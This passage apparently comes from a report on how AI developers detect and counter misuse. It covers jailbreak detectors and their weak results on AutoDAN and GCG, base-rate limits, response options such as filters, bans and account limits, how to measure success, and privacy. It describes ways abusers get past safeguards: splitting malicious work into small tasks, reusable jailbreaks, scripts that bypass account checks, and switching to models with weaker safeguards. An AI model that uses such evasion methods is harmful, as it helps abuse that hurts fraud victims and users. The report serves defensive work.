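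This worked only with enough labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, and allowed false alarms on 0.3% of harmless prompts, the version retrained weekly caught 97.3%. The version retrained monthly caught 95.6%, almost exactly the same as one that was never retrained.

The detector also performed poorly on kinds of attack that were new to it. Piet and colleagues built a second system for these, which examines prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to ten different forbidden requests and counts how many kinds of harmful answer come back. If there are five or more, the prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak.

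| Attacks that produced harmful answers | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by the second system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN, an unfamiliar computer-generated attack | 10% | 51% |
| GCG, another unfamiliar computer-generated attack | 14% | 79% |

The second system caught 95.9% of familiar jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. These rates make it better suited to finding new threats for analysts than to blocking users automatically.

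The base-rate problem applies here as well. About one in six prompts in this dataset was a jailbreak, which is surely far more than in ordinary traffic. If the true share were one in 10,000, a million prompts would contain 100 jailbreaks. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that caught all 100 would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

The results are also three years behind current practice. The researchers simulated demand and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. They also relied on jailbreaks changing slowly, which may no longer be true. The second system wouldn't help against the spam network, because the network made no forbidden requests for it to test.

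Rapid response, an earlier approach from 2024, uses a model to turn a few examples of a new jailbreak into many variations, then trains a filter on them. It suits community monitoring because a forum post can provide the first example before the jailbreak is common in the developer's own traffic.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on whether the problem lies in a product feature, a request or a group of accounts. The ratings in the table are judgements.

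| Response | Speed | Cost to the developer | Main side effect | How operators may react |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the product | Weeks or months | High at first, then low | Makes a feature less convenient for everyone | Look for another feature |
| Update a filter | Hours to weeks | Low to medium | Blocks some honest requests | Reword or split the request |
| Limit accounts | Days | Low | Slows honest heavy users | Open more accounts |
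| Ban accounts | Hours, once reviewed | Medium, because of reviews and appeals | Cuts off some innocent customers | Return under new names |
| Warn other companies | Days | Low | Can spread a mistake or private data | Move to a company that got no warning |
| Go to court | Months or years | High | May reveal how the developer detects abuse | Hide their identity or move abroad |

Changing the product makes most sense when the technique relies on a particular feature. For example, an assistant could ask for permission before saving anything to memory from a prompt that arrived in a link. This would weaken every "summarise with AI" button that tries to plant a memory, whoever made it. Banning the accounts that submit these prompts would punish the victims, because the accounts belong to the people who clicked the buttons.

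A filter works well for requests that are harmful in themselves, such as one for a faked nude. It is less useful when the user can split the work into smaller tasks. In one malware case, Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work this way. Filters can also block the people they are meant to protect. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, so a filter that rejected anything resembling a scam message would mostly block people who were checking for scams.

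Account limits address abuse that depends on large amounts of free output, like the spam network on Claude's free service. If a free account allows 20 reviews a day, someone who wants 10,000 needs 500 accounts. Halving the limit doubles that to 1,000, but also affects a student who wants 15 answers the night before an exam. Limits on new accounts would probably do less harm. They won't stop everyone, since Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers trying to use a public script that supposedly opens premium accounts automatically and gets past text-message checks.

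Determined operators of coordinated networks come back after they are banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers unauthorised access to Claude, and the operator regained access within days. It also banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. These operations were unusually well funded, and a small spam business might give up sooner.

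Such cases suggest that a developer should find as much of a network as possible before banning any of it, but the abuse continues in the meantime. Temporary limits are a reasonable compromise if the harm is low. For something like sexualised images of real people, the developer should immediately stop the accounts it knows about.

An AI developer can warn other companies, which may be able to stop parts of a business that a ban doesn't affect. Anthropic shared details of the dating apps with other AI companies whose models the studio used, and with Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. For a network of fake reviews, the shopping site may be able to do more than the AI developer because it can remove the reviews. The developer should tell these companies how confident it is in its findings, because a wrongly flagged customer could lose access to several services at once.

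Going to court rarely stops a technique quickly. The FTC's case against Growth Cave took 11 months to settle, although the owners' lifetime ban from selling business opportunities goes further than any account ban could. An AI company that sued a seller would first have to identify them and show which law or contract they had broken.

### Judging whether the response worked

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success. It can rise because detection has improved, abuse has increased, or the developer is banning more innocent people.

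How long a technique keeps working is more informative. Testers can try a known method every day and record when it stops working. If jailbreaks used to last a week and now last two days, a seller has to find new ones more than three times as often. The developer should count a technique as working as long as any version of it does.

Developers could also track the price of resold accounts, as Hughes and colleagues proposed doing for faked nudes. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that says it can sell cheap access by using free credits, including a $100 bonus from Amazon's cloud service. If Amazon tightened the rules on those credits and resellers then raised their prices, that would be some evidence that the change had worked. Developers would need to check advertised prices, though, because many sellers of cheap accounts never deliver.

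To measure the volume of abuse, the developer needs random samples of all traffic, taken the same way before and after the response. Suppose reviewers find 50 spam conversations in 10,000 before the response and 30 in 10,000 afterwards. The share has fallen by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.37, so abuse has probably fallen, but by an uncertain amount. Reviewers can limit the loss of privacy by having a model sort the conversations first, provided they also check some of those it filters out.

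Some of that fall may come from people moving to another tool. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's answers on hacking to train its own model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A developer can't see its rivals' traffic, but posts in practitioner communities may show where people are going. A sudden run of posts asking which chatbot still writes reviews would suggest that a safeguard is working and that other companies should expect more requests.

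Finally, the developer should measure harm to legitimate users, including how many honest requests it blocks and how long wrongly banned customers wait to get their accounts back. Because appeals alone will understate this harm, the developer could also review a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone complained.

### Privacy and tipping off operators

People tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their employers, and many would object to a company searching those conversations. Platformer points out that another company could use technology like Clio for advertising or surveillance. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find Clio invasive, and that even aggregated data can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it.

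These concerns justify strict limits on searches that staff can link to accounts. A developer could require a written reason for each search, restrict it to the relevant dates, delete irrelevant results and let an outside auditor inspect the search log. It should also be honest about whom a rule protects. Reselling access breaks Anthropic's terms and costs it money, but a reseller's customer may only want a cheaper chatbot, so suspected reselling is a much weaker reason to read private conversations than a suspected romance scam.

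Watching practitioner communities raises a different objection, because most of their members do nothing wrong. A developer shouldn't compare a paid group's member list with its own customers' email addresses, since membership is weak evidence of what someone has done, and fear of being watched could stop people from asking ordinary questions. It is fairer to take a description of the technique from the group and search all accounts for harmful use of it. Even then, using the same template as a spammer shouldn't count as an offence.

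Operators can also learn from what developers publish. In OpenAI's October 2025 report, a scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which people had been discussing online as a sign of AI writing. After OpenAI and Meta published reports on Stop News, its use of AI-generated images fell sharply, according to a French government agency. The operators may have found images less useful once people were looking out for them, or may have become better at hiding.

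Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to connect related operations. When Anthropic exposed one operation, it published enough detail for OpenAI to link it to another that OpenAI had disrupted. Companies can often describe the general behaviour publicly and share account names and technical details privately. Anthropic did this with the dating apps, giving the publishers' identities directly to Apple and Google.

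In a small paid group, a developer's response can expose the observer. If a seller shares a prompt with 40 members and it stops working the next morning, the seller will suspect that one of them passed it on. The developer can reduce this risk by finding the same pattern independently in its usage records and blocking the wider technique, so that the prompt fails along with many others the group has never seen. Waiting a few weeks would also protect the observer, but is hard to justify if people are being hurt in the meantime.
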